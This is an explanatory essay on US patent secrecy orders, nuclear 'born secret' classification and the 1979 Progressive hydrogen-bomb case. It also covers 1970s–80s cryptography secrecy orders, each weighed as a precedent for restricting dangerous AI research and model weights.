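# Patent secrecy orders and classification as ways to restrict dangerous AI

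## How a US patent secrecy order works

A patent secrecy order forbids disclosure of an invention in a patent application and withholds the patent. The US Commissioner for Patents issues the order at a government agency's request. Congress created this power in its present form in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Orders can cover inventions that private people made with private money, so some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cite the Act, along with the classification of nuclear research, as a precedent for keeping hazardous AI methods secret. How good a precedent it is depends on what triggers an order, whom it binds, how long it lasts, and whether such orders have kept anything secret.

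### What a patent trades

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly on an invention in exchange for disclosing how it works, so that others can build on it at once and copy it freely when the monopoly ends. An inventor who doesn't want to disclose the invention can instead keep it as a trade secret, which is commercially valuable information that its owner protects by keeping it confidential. The government normally keeps information secret by classifying it, which means an official marks it secret under a presidential executive order, usually because the government owns, produced or controls it.

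States worry about the disclosure a patent requires because foreign engineers and intelligence services can read published patents. *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* (Keller, 2026) calls patent filings the world's largest open-source intelligence database.

Congress first allowed the patent office to keep inventions secret in 1917, but only until the end of the First World War. It revived the power in July 1940, before the United States entered the Second World War. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) reconstructs how that programme ran. Officials from four agencies reviewed the applications that patent examiners passed to them. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose secrecy, but all four had to agree before the office lifted it, and the inventor could not appeal. The office issued roughly 11,200 orders, then rescinded nearly all of them together on 30 November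 1945. Fewer than 800 were still in force at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy. The 1951 Act made the power permanent and added one-year terms and a right of appeal. However, President Truman's emergency declaration of 1950 kept orders in force without renewal until the late 1970s.

### From filing to order

The Act now forms chapter 17 of title 35 of the U.S. Code, *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, sections 181 to 188. When an application arrives at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), a small group of examiners screens it for subjects that might concern a defense agency. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) summarises a court motion in which two federal employees' unions described this work. According to the motion, some 25 of the office's nearly 9,000 examiners screen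 about 600,000 applications a year as a side duty, spending little more than two minutes on each. The unions had a reason to understate the task, because they wanted to show that the office does hardly any national security work. But the figures are plausible, since they come to about 800 hours a year for each screener.

A reviewer may be able to match an application against a list of sensitive subjects in two minutes, but not to work out what an unfamiliar algorithm could do. Screening therefore depends heavily on the list, called the Patent Security Category Review List, which the defense agencies supply. The Federation of American Scientists' public archive, *Invention Secrecy*, holds an edition from January 1971 and a redacted one from May 2009. Both are too old to show whether the current list names AI methods. A law student's article, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026),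 proposes giving inventors more notice of which inventions are most likely to receive an order.

Under Section 181 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code, *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the procedure depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention, for instance because it paid for the research. If it does, the head of the interested agency need only believe that disclosure "might" harm national security. If it doesn't, the Commissioner applies the "might" test first and opens applications that meet it to the defense agencies, one of which must then conclude that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". The threshold is therefore higher for private work, at least on paper. In both cases the agency decides whether the test is met, the statute does not define harm, and the Commissioner must issue the order once the agency gives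 notice.

National security is the only ground for a secrecy order under section 181. In 2012 the USPTO asked for public comment on extending the orders to inventions important to the country's "economic security", an idea that came from the House of Representatives. Gross recounts that industry and lawyers' groups said the change would deprive inventors of technical information and drive research away from the patent system. Section 181 still does not cover economic security.

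The Commissioner can issue a secrecy order only if someone has filed a patent application, because Section 181 concerns the harm that would follow from publishing an application or granting a patent. An inventor who never files and keeps the work as a trade secret is therefore outside the procedure.

### What the order forbids

A secrecy order covers the invention itself as well as the patent application. Under the USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022), a chapter of the examiners' manual, the applicant may not publish the invention in any form. The applicant also may not describe it to anyone who did not know of it before the order's date, including the applicant's own employees, unless the order permits it. The order also covers other applications that contain a significant part of the same subject matter. If the applicant has already told a US citizen in the United States about the invention,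 the applicant must warn that person about the order and the penalties. If the applicant has told a foreign national, the applicant must not tell that person about the order and must report the person's name and address to the patent office.

While a secrecy order is in force, examiners with security clearances still review the application in a secure location, according to the USPTO's *Examination of Secrecy Order Cases* (2013). The office will not issue the patent during that time, so an application that passes is suspended until the order ends.

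If an applicant violates the order, the Commissioner may treat the invention as abandoned as of the violation under section 182, and the applicant then loses the patent and every claim for compensation. Under section 186 a court may also impose a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The criminal penalty applies only to someone who knows of the order and discloses the invention wilfully. A second inventor who reaches the same result independently, and has never heard of the order, commits no offence by publishing it. This is a serious gap when several laboratories are close to finding the same method.

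The Act also stops inventors from avoiding a secrecy order by applying for a patent in another country first. Under section 184, an inventor needs a foreign filing licence to apply abroad for a patent on an invention made in the United States, if they do so before applying in the US or within six months afterwards. Filing at the USPTO counts as a request for the licence, so most applicants never think about it. Anyone who needs the licence sooner can petition for it, and in its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) the USPTO expected 6,948 such petitions a year from people with no US application on file. An inventor who files abroad without a required licence loses the right to a US patent, although the USPTO can grant the licence retroactively for an honest error. A wilful violation carries the same criminal penalties as breaching a secrecy order.

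### Getting out, and getting paid

A secrecy order lasts one year. The Commissioner must renew it for another year whenever the agency behind it determines that the national interest still requires secrecy, with no limit on the number of renewals. An order in force during a war continues until a year after hostilities end, and one in force during a declared national emergency continues until six months after the emergency ends. The Federation of American Scientists observed of the 2017 figures that most orders are renewed year after year.

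An applicant who objects must first petition the patent office to rescind the order. As the USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026) explains, the office forwards the petition to the defense agency, so the agency that asked for secrecy decides whether it should continue. If the petition is refused, the applicant has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. More than 6,000 orders are in force, but the USPTO expects only about five petitions for rescission a year, and about 20 for permission to disclose or other modifications. In *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026) told inventors that they cannot go to court to have an order lifted.

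Section 183 lets an applicant claim compensation from the agency for damage caused by the order, for the government's use of the invention, or for both. The applicant can file a claim once the patent office has found the invention otherwise fit for a patent. If the two sides cannot settle, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers just, and the applicant can sue for the rest. Losses are hard to prove because an inventor who may not show the invention to customers or investors has no sales or offers to present as evidence. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* describes a 1980 case, *Constant v. United States*, in which the court accepted that lost financing and licensing deals could support a claim. After trial, the inventor recovered nothing because the evidence of loss was speculative. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who sued over an order in 2014, settled with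 the government the next year for $63,000.

### Three grades of secrecy

Secrecy orders vary considerably in severity. The Defense Department uses three types, and only its Armed Services Patent Advisory Board may recommend an order on the department's behalf, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

A Type 1 order is effectively an export limit. It applies to critical technology with a military or space use. The owner may use the technical data widely within the United States as long as nobody exports it unlawfully, and may also seek patents in 18 listed countries that have security agreements with the United States, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea. A Type 2 order covers data that is classified, or that an official could properly classify, when the owner already has a security agreement with the department. The owner handles the application like any other classified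 document and may share it with people cleared to see it.

Type 3, the general secrecy order, is the strictest. It bars disclosure to anyone without the Commissioner's written consent, though the office often attaches a permit that loosens this restriction. Agencies outside the Defense Department use type 3, and the department itself uses it for classifiable inventions whose owners have no security agreement with it. A private company with no defense work would have no such agreement.

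### How often the government uses the power

The patent office reports its secrecy order totals each fiscal year, which ends on 30 September, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* collects them.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders rescinded | In force at year's end | New John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 21 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 29 |
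| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 1 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 25 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0 |

New orders rose almost eightfold in four years, and most of the rise came in 2024. The Navy sponsored 168 of that year's orders and the Air Force 113. Another 46 came from the Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon's export control office, which had sponsored two the year before. The Army sponsored 12, NASA and the research agency DARPA five between them, the National Security Agency two and the Department of Energy one. The other nine were of foreign origin. By type, 145 were type 1 export-control orders, 103 were type 2 (including the nine foreign ones) and 102 were type 3, with six more from agencies outside the Defense Department. Type 2 orders on classified material changed most sharply, from eight to 94.

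The last column, which counts John Doe orders, matters most for AI. The patent office uses this term for a secrecy order on a private inventor's application in which the government has no property interest. There were 39 in fiscal 2017 and, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018), 43 in fiscal 2018. The count was one in 2022, 25 in 2023 and none in 2024, and Hansen puts it at 18 for fiscal 2025. Because the 2024 surge included no John Doe orders, it doesn't indicate that the government was restricting more private research. The later rebound suggests that the government hadn't stopped imposing these orders either.

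Hansen also reports 6,543 orders in force in fiscal 2025, a net rise of 72. If the office rescinded between 0 and 40 orders, as it did in each of the previous five years, it imposed between 72 and 112 new ones. That would make 2024 a one-year spike. It would also put the 2025 total of new orders above the "about 50" a year that the unions gave the court, a figure that fits 2020 and 2021 but no year since.

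### Did secrecy hold, and what did it cost?

The best evidence on whether secrecy orders work comes from Gross's study of the wartime programme, which was much larger than the modern one. The patent office ordered secrecy for about one in 25 applications during the war, compared with 1,171 out of 5.8 million, or about one in 5,000, between 2005 and 2015. The number of orders does not measure how well they work.

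Gross took the nearly 2.5 million US patents granted from 1920 to 1979 and used the archives of three wartime agencies to find 8,475 applications that had been under secrecy orders, about three quarters of the likely total. He left out Manhattan Project patents because they stayed secret after the general release of 1945. He compared the secret applications with 13,131 patents whose applications wartime reviewers had formally considered for secrecy but decided not to restrict. This comparison group is good but imperfect. Officials had thought those inventions sensitive enough to examine, but the ones they kept secret were on average more important, judging by how often later patents cited them.

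To test whether the orders kept inventions secret, Gross tracked 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the title of a patent filed between 1940 and 1945. He measured how often each turned up in the text of other patents and in books scanned by Google. Until 1945, words from secret patents followed the same trend as words from other patents. In 1945, as the orders were lifted, use of the words from secret patents jumped, and it stayed higher for at least a decade. Words from patents that reviewers had considered for secrecy but did not restrict showed no such jump. Gross concluded that the orders had largely kept sensitive technology out of public view.

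Wartime secrecy orders reduced later patenting mainly among firms without a government customer. Gross compared firms by the share of their wartime applications in a given technology that the patent office had made secret, and checked whether they still patented in that technology after the war. Among firms that had no contract with the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran the government's wartime research, going from none of these applications being secret to all of them lowered the chance of patenting in that technology in 1946–1950 by about 40 percentage points. For those with few pre-war patents, the drop was 67 points. Some of the effect lasted until 1960. Contractors showed no significant change. Patent records don't show whether the affected firms stopped inventing or turned to trade secrets. Gross leans towards the first explanation, because a switch to trade secrets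 should have shown up most in large firms and the effect was strongest in small ones.

Gross also looked for effects on products by searching the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

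The orders also hindered later invention. The office lifted nearly all of them on one day, so an application from 1940 had usually spent years longer in secrecy than one from 1945, which let Gross compare long secrecy with short. Among firms that were not contractors, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited by a later patent than those filed in 1940, after allowing for ordinary differences between years and technologies. Most of the gap came from citing patents filed three or four years afterwards. Gross reads this as a temporary loss of follow-on work, after which inventors caught up.

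Gross's findings on the harm done by wartime orders probably overstate the harm the programme does now, because today's orders are few and mostly cover inventions in which the government has a stake, much like those of the contractors whom the wartime orders did not harm. A wide programme aimed at private AI companies would look more like the wartime one and would fall on the kind of firm that Gross found most affected. It could also harm them more, because a modern order can last for decades. Nearly all the wartime orders had ended by late 1945, less than five and a half years after the programme began, and Gross warns that longer secrecy might have had very different effects.

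The finding that secrecy held is harder to apply to AI. Secrecy orders were one of several wartime security measures, including ordinary classification, and Gross's method cannot separate their effects. The method also measures only what appeared in patents and books, so it would not detect a foreign government that stole an application and kept quiet about it.

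## Nuclear weapons research: secrecy without a patent application

### Secrecy the physicists chose

Nuclear physicists began keeping their work secret before any government required it. In 1934 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons released by one reaction set off further reactions. He feared it could lead to a bomb, and publishing the patent would have revealed how it worked, so in 1936 he assigned it to the British Admiralty, which could keep it secret.

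The idea became urgent after chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, Szilard, by then at Columbia University, began pressing American, British and French physicists in February 1939 to hold back their papers on fission. Most of the Americans and British, and the editors of the main journals, agreed to a scheme that protected the physicists' careers. Authors would submit papers as usual, so that the journals recorded who had made each discovery first, and the journals would print them later. The scheme still failed in 1939, partly because of poor communication with Frédéric Joliot's group in France and partly because some American physicists saw no need for it.

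The US government preferred to let scientists censor fission research themselves. In April 1940 an admiral observing a meeting of its uranium committee suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. By June the physicist Gregory Breit had set up a committee that reviewed fission papers before publication and sent the sensitive ones to only a few researchers.

The most important paper that physicists withheld in 1940 reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The result meant that graphite, a form of carbon, would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that they split more uranium. American reactor builders used graphite. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it for their key experiments.

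Withholding the graphite result was valuable only because the Germans had made a measurement error that the paper would have exposed. They already had the idea and the equipment but lacked a second measurement to compare with their own. The physicists could not have known this in advance, so they had to withhold many results to be sure of withholding the one that mattered. Quist says only that the German programme "might have been significantly different" with the American figures. This caution is justified, because a working reactor would still have left Germany far from a bomb.

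Conditions also favoured voluntary secrecy. Few people worked on fission, most of them feared Nazi Germany, and the delayed-publication scheme let them keep credit for their discoveries. Even so, it came late. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that scientists had freely published the basic science behind the bomb over the preceding decades.

### Secret by definition

Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. An early draft would have left basic research free and restricted only the related technical information. Its drafters struggled to separate the two, and news of Soviet spying in early 1946 made Congress more cautious. The final text, reprinted in *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments* (Udell, 1976), created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material,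 or using that material to generate power.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the 1946 Act and remains in force. It defines Restricted Data as information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy (Department of Energy, *Restricted Data*). Information leaves this category only when the government declassifies it or formally moves it to another category.

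Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment of creation, whereas other information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. The definition depends on the information's subject, regardless of who produced it or paid for it. A physicist who works out a weapon design at home, without seeing a government document, has produced Restricted Data. According to Quist, nuclear information is treated differently because a new discovery might be so important that even a short wait for an official's decision would be too long.

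The rule therefore covers people who never file for a patent and people who independently repeat a suppressed result, both of whom a patent secrecy order misses. Its weakness is that people can create secret information without realising it. The government has softened the rule for one field, isotope separation. Under notices published in 1967 and 1972, researchers could work openly on most new methods until a method showed a reasonable potential to produce practical quantities of special nuclear material.

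Producing Restricted Data is not in itself a crime. Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, someone who communicates it intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. Someone who communicates it with "reason to believe" that it will be used for either purpose faces up to ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine. Acquiring Restricted Data is a crime only if the person intends to cause such an injury or give such an advantage.

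The rule is stricter for insiders. Section 2277 of the U.S. Code, *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, makes it an offence for current and former federal employees, contractors and licensees to knowingly pass Restricted Data to an unauthorised person if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data. The prosecution does not have to show that they expected any harm.

The government can also act before a disclosure. Under section 2280 of the U.S. Code, when the department judges that someone is about to break the Act, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction. The person then gets a hearing before a judge, which an inventor under a patent secrecy order does not get. But the government must first find out what the person is planning.

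Restricted Data is never automatically declassified, however old it is, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). The U.S. Code requires the department to review the category continuously and to release whatever can be published without "undue risk" to national defence. For data mainly about the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree to the release, and the President settles any dispute between the two departments.

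The Acts have separate rules for patents. The 1946 Act barred patents on inventions useful solely for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, cancelled existing ones and provided for compensation. Since 1954 the bar has covered only inventions useful solely in atomic weapons. Under section 2181 of the U.S. Code, anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy must also send the government a full description within 180 days of realising that it is useful, unless they have described it in a patent application by then. Inventors therefore cannot lawfully hide such an invention from the government by keeping it as a trade secret. However, the rule depends on inventors recognising that their invention has such a use and reporting it.

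### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the government tried to enforce the Act against a magazine, and the case showed how hard it is to keep a secret that outsiders can work out. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, had commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to investigate nuclear secrecy. Morland had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had never held a security clearance. Over six months he pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works by studying public sources, touring weapons plants with official permission and interviewing employees. The editors sent his draft to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details.

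Department officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March. Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication the next day, then considered whether to continue the ban until a full trial.

The government accepted that some of Morland's facts were already public. It argued that the danger came from explaining concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another" (Warren 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). On this view, a collection of public facts can itself be secret. The magazine answered that any diligent person could find the information, and that other countries either had it or could get it.

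Expert witnesses disagreed about how secret the design was. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the atomic bomb, said for the government that the design was not in the public literature and that he did not believe outside scientists knew it. Theodore Postol, who worked at a government laboratory, said for the magazine that a competent physicist could derive it from a published encyclopedia article. Warren relied on written statements and declined to appoint a panel of experts because he thought it would only add opinions to both sides.

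Warren decided that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. He also considered the skill needed to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and to guess correctly where facts were missing. He thought the article might help "a medium size nation to move faster" by sparing it dead ends, though he did not think it would let anyone build a bomb at home, since that takes heavy industry and a team of capable scientists. He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had left an elementary step out of their equation for a chain reaction, and that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Like the graphite result, this example supports his view because it shows that a simple correction can greatly help someone who is stuck.

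The ban was a prior restraint, meaning that the government blocked speech before publication. US courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. The leading precedent was the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people. Courts have since treated his wording as the test for a prior restraint on national security grounds. Mark and Scher expect this test to apply to any scheme for classifying AI research.

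Warren gave three reasons for treating *The Progressive* differently from the Pentagon Papers. The Papers described events three to 20 years old, whereas the hydrogen bomb was a current weapon. The government had shown little harm from the Papers beyond embarrassment. And no statute had specifically covered them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act prohibited communicating Restricted Data. Warren also reasoned that a later court could repair the damage to press freedom if he wrongly stopped the article, but nobody could repair the damage from a nuclear war that he might help to bring about by wrongly allowing it. He proposed mediation, and issued the injunction when the parties did not agree to it.

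The harm from nuclear war would be irreparable, but Warren's case that the harm was direct and immediate is weak. By his own account, the article could speed up a foreign weapons programme, which would still need factories, materials and scientists before anyone could use a bomb. He met the test by treating the acceleration itself as the harm. This standard is much looser than Stewart's requirement that harm "surely" result, and a court that adopted it could block the publication of much scientific work.

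No appeals court decided whether Warren was right, because the secret came out first. Officials helped to reveal it during the lawsuit by swearing that the article contained Restricted Data, which confirmed that Morland's design was substantially correct. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained about this in a letter to a senator. The department classified the letter, but a student newspaper in California printed it. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union also found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government had declassified the report by mistake, but Warren ruled that the mistake did not make its contents public.

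Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to another senator describing what he had worked out from public sources. The department classified his letter and obtained an order to stop the student newspaper from printing it. The *Madison Press Connection*, which the order did not cover, printed it on 16 September. The government dropped its cases. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), an order of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dated 1 October, consists of one word, "dismissed". Morland's article appeared in November, and in 1980 the Justice Department announced it would not prosecute anyone over the affair.

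The injunction had delayed the article by about six months. The born-secret rule in principle bound everyone who knew the design, but the government had to find and sue each person who was about to publish, and its effort failed when a newspaper it had not reached published the information. The rule may have more effect through people who obey it without being sued. Mark and Scher suggest that nuclear secrecy has had some indirect success, since only nine states have nuclear weapons and there are no well-known reports of anyone else having them. But the government also controls plutonium and enriched uranium, which are much harder to copy than an article, so it is unclear from this record how much of the success is due to secrecy.

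### Can an AI model be born secret?

An AI model could combine scattered public facts into a working design, as Morland did. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the model's answer might then be Restricted Data, even if all its training material was public. They compare such a model to John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who used public information to design an atomic bomb on paper in 1976. The government then classified his work. Zhang and Henderson expect the risk to grow as models approach the ability of an undergraduate physicist. Leading models have since passed that level.

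Zhang and Henderson also ask whether the model itself could be secret, as well as its answers. That depends, they say, on who holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and can filter what users receive. If the filter reliably blocks weapon designs, they suggest, only an answer that got through would be secret. A company with an open model publishes the weights, so users can remove the safeguards and the company cannot take the weights back. If someone could extract a weapon design from the published weights, those weights, or the part of them that holds the design, might have been secret from the moment training put it there.

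The Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. § 2274) makes it an offence to communicate "information involving or incorporating Restricted Data", which is broad enough to include a file of model weights. A company that publishes weights that contain a weapon design has arguably communicated the design to everyone who downloads them. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers has not, at least until the model outputs the design to a user.

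It is much less certain that a company would be committing a crime, because the Act also requires intent or a reason to believe that the data "will be" used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson argue that Warren set a low bar for this requirement. In their reading, once he had found the article dangerous, he assumed that the magazine had reason to believe it would cause harm. The requirement might be even easier to prove against AI companies, because they have publicly warned that their models could help people make nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson quote one such warning from Anthropic in October 2024.

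Zhang and Henderson are right that Warren did not analyse the editors' state of mind separately, but their reading leaves out a reason that the facts he recorded supply. A week before the government sued, the department's top lawyer telephoned the editors and told them that the article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would injure the United States. Another official repeated the warning in person the next day. An AI company that had received a similar warning about a particular model would be in much the same position as the magazine. A company that had only said that advanced models might one day be dangerous would not, because such a general warning is weak evidence that it had reason to believe that particular data would be misused. Warren was also deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, for which the government had to show only that it was likely to win, whereas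 a criminal court would require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The government's best chance of using the Act against a dangerous model would therefore be to warn the company before it released the weights and then seek an injunction. If the court treated the weights as speech, the government would still have to satisfy the test for a prior restraint. Current and former federal contractors may be more exposed, because section 2277 applies to them and does not require that they had reason to expect harm. But they would have to know, or have reason to believe, that the model was disclosing Restricted Data.

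These rules give companies a reason not to test their models for nuclear knowledge. A developer that tests carefully may acquire the "reason to believe" that makes releasing the model a crime, while one that never tests has a better defence. A developer without cleared staff may also be unable to tell whether a design its model produces is correct. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and guidance on testing, and to offer a process that smaller companies can use, not only the few large ones with contacts in Washington. They also doubt that restricting information will work at all once ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that the government might do better to intervene at a later stage. For nuclear weapons, it could do so by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, since anyone with a design still needs one of them.

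## Cryptography: secrecy orders on private researchers

Cryptography is the closest precedent for AI because the government used the Invention Secrecy Act to restrict civilian work in mathematics and software. Unlike nuclear weapon designs, cryptographic ideas are not automatically classified ("born secret"), so officials who wanted to keep an academic's work quiet had to rely on secrecy orders, export licences, the terms of research grants and persuasion.

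The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own. According to *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a 1980 report by the House Committee on Government Operations, the agency wanted to limit public research on cryptography because published work could show foreign governments that their codes were weak, leading them to adopt stronger ones, and could reveal principles on which American codes relied.

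### Two orders in one month

In October 1977 a foundation that handles patents for the University of Wisconsin applied to patent a cipher device that protected computers from intruders. George Davida, an associate professor at the university's Milwaukee campus, had invented it with a grant from the National Science Foundation. On 21 April 1978 the patent foundation, Davida and a graduate student received a secrecy order requested by the NSA. It forbade them to discuss the invention with anyone except federal agents, under threat of a fine and prison. Nobody told them why the device was dangerous, how long the order would last or how to appeal.

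Davida found the order almost impossible to obey in a university. He heard of it by telephone, while students waiting to see him listened. The departmental secretary might already have sent his technical report to anyone who asked, and he had put some of the material in a grant proposal. He now had to name the people he had sent the report to, and he worried that he would have to prove he was not the source of any leak.

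The university's chancellor wrote to the director of the NSF, and newspapers across the country reported the story. The patent office lifted the order in June, although the foundation never used the formal procedure for challenging it. In *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, Bremer (1978) credited the university administration's efforts with getting the order lifted.

Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the order a bureaucratic error. A middle manager had requested it although the material had already appeared in print, and Inman now made senior staff review such requests. He also acknowledged that the power depended on a patent application, saying that the NSA would not have sought an order if Davida had published the work in a journal instead. The government had long acted on the same principle with its own codes. In 1937 the Army's Signal Corps judged two inventions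 by the cryptologist William Friedman so important that it filed no patent application for them.

In the same month as the Davida order, the NSA obtained another secrecy order on a voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller had applied for the patent on 20 October 1977 and planned to sell the scrambler cheaply. The order barred them from disclosing how the device worked, which also made it hard to market.

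This time Inman made the decision himself. A reader's comment on *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) quotes an internal NSA history of the dispute. Two of the agency's directorates opposed the order. One official pointed out that the scrambler used spread spectrum, which spreads a signal over many radio frequencies. So many unclassified systems already used it, the official said, that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations directorate disagreed, and Inman chose to "err on the side of national security".

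Nicolai publicly accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The patent office lifted the order on 11 October 1978, nine days before the inventors' one-year deadline to apply abroad and keep their original filing date. They received their US patent in February 1980. Inman complained that the affair had helped them sell the scrambler, since customers could assume that anything the NSA wanted to restrict must be good.

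### An order on work already presented abroad

The third order concerned a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one person convince another that they know a secret without revealing anything about it. Feige, Fiat and Shamir used the idea in *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity* to design a way for people to prove who they are. A dishonest shop or an eavesdropper can copy an ordinary password when its owner uses it. With their scheme, a smart card could prove that it was genuine without revealing anything that would help a forger.

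In a simplified version, everyone uses the same public number *n*, the product of two large primes that nobody knows. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by *n*. The card holds a secret number *s*, and its owner publishes the square, *v* = *s*². Finding *s* from *v* is as hard as finding the two primes, and the scheme relies on nobody being able to do that in a reasonable time.

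To identify itself, the card picks a new random number *r* and sends *r*² to the machine checking it. The machine randomly requests either *r* or *r* × *s*, squares the reply, and checks that the result is *r*² or *r*² × *v*, respectively. A forger who correctly guesses the request in advance can prepare a reply that passes. But anyone able to answer both requests could divide one answer by the other to get *s*, so a forger without *s* has about an even chance of passing each round, and about a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds. The exchange reveals nothing about *s* because the machine receives only one of the two answers in each round, and each looks like a random number.

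The three inventors were Israelis who had done the work at the Weizmann Institute in Israel with Israeli money. They applied for a US patent on 9 July 1986. According to Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, the application mentioned possible military uses, so the patent office had to send it to all the defense agencies. The Army asked for a secrecy order, and the office issued one on 6 January 1987, three days before its six-month deadline. The order forbade the inventors to disclose the work and, as such orders usually did, required them to warn Americans who knew of it and report foreigners who did.

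By then they had lectured on it at universities in Israel, Europe and the United States, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Berkeley and at a cryptography conference in Santa Barbara. They had also submitted a paper to a conference in New York, and Adi Shamir wrote to its organisers that they now had to destroy their copies and warn everyone who had handled the paper. The order only drew attention to the research. In Toronto, a reader of an online cryptography forum posted a news report about the order with the title of a related paper and the institute's address, and suggested that others write for a copy (Outerbridge 1987, *Closing the Barn Door, American Style*).

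The conference organisers told colleagues about the order, and several Bell Labs scientists and a *New York Times* reporter preparing a front-page story called the NSA. The government rescinded the order within two days but took another six weeks to tell Shamir officially. The official reason for rescinding it was that the inventors were not US citizens. Defense Department spokesmen added that the Army would not have asked for the order if it had known this, or known that the work was already public. Shamir believed the NSA had intervened on the inventors' side, but the agency would not confirm this. He gave his talk in New York in May to about 300 people. The Weizmann Institute later patented the scheme, and satellite television companies used it in their subscribers' cards, according to the institute's *Protecting Computer Systems and Communication Networks*.

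The government had leverage over the Israelis only because they wanted an American patent, so it had no comparable leverage over foreigners in their audiences who had not applied for one. If the order had stood, it would mainly have silenced the inventors and the Americans they warned, while researchers elsewhere kept working on the same ideas.

### The House committee's constitutional doubts

The House committee published its 1980 report after a nine-month study of how far the government could classify or claim information that private people created. It found that a secrecy order rested on an agency's opinion, which nobody outside the agency could overrule. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified, or tested the Act against the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

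The committee also doubted that the Act met the Fifth Amendment's requirement of just compensation when the government takes private property. It called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, while the armed services' patent board had requested more than 41,000 orders since 1940. The department had denied ten of the claims and settled eight.

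The patent office held that a secrecy order still bound an inventor who abandoned a patent application, because the order covered the idea and not just the application. But when inventors sought compensation, defense agencies argued that an idea had no recognisable value until the office had found it patentable. The committee also objected that the government could not hold both positions.

A Justice Department witness declined to tell the committee whether the Act was constitutional, because the department might have to defend it. He said the government had never prosecuted anyone for breaching an order. The department's lawyers had been franker in private about the arms export regulations, which required a licence to send cryptographic information abroad. In May 1978 they advised the President's science adviser that these rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint when applied to ideas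 that private scientists had developed. They thought a requirement to submit work for review before publication might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and proper procedural safeguards.

Inman disagreed and cited *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), in which an appeals court upheld export controls on technical data about missiles. The Justice Department answered that the case concerned blueprints and similar data for making military equipment, and left open what the government could do about cryptographic ideas. The distinction matters for any attempt to restrict research, because a general method is less directly useful for building a weapon than manufacturing drawings are.

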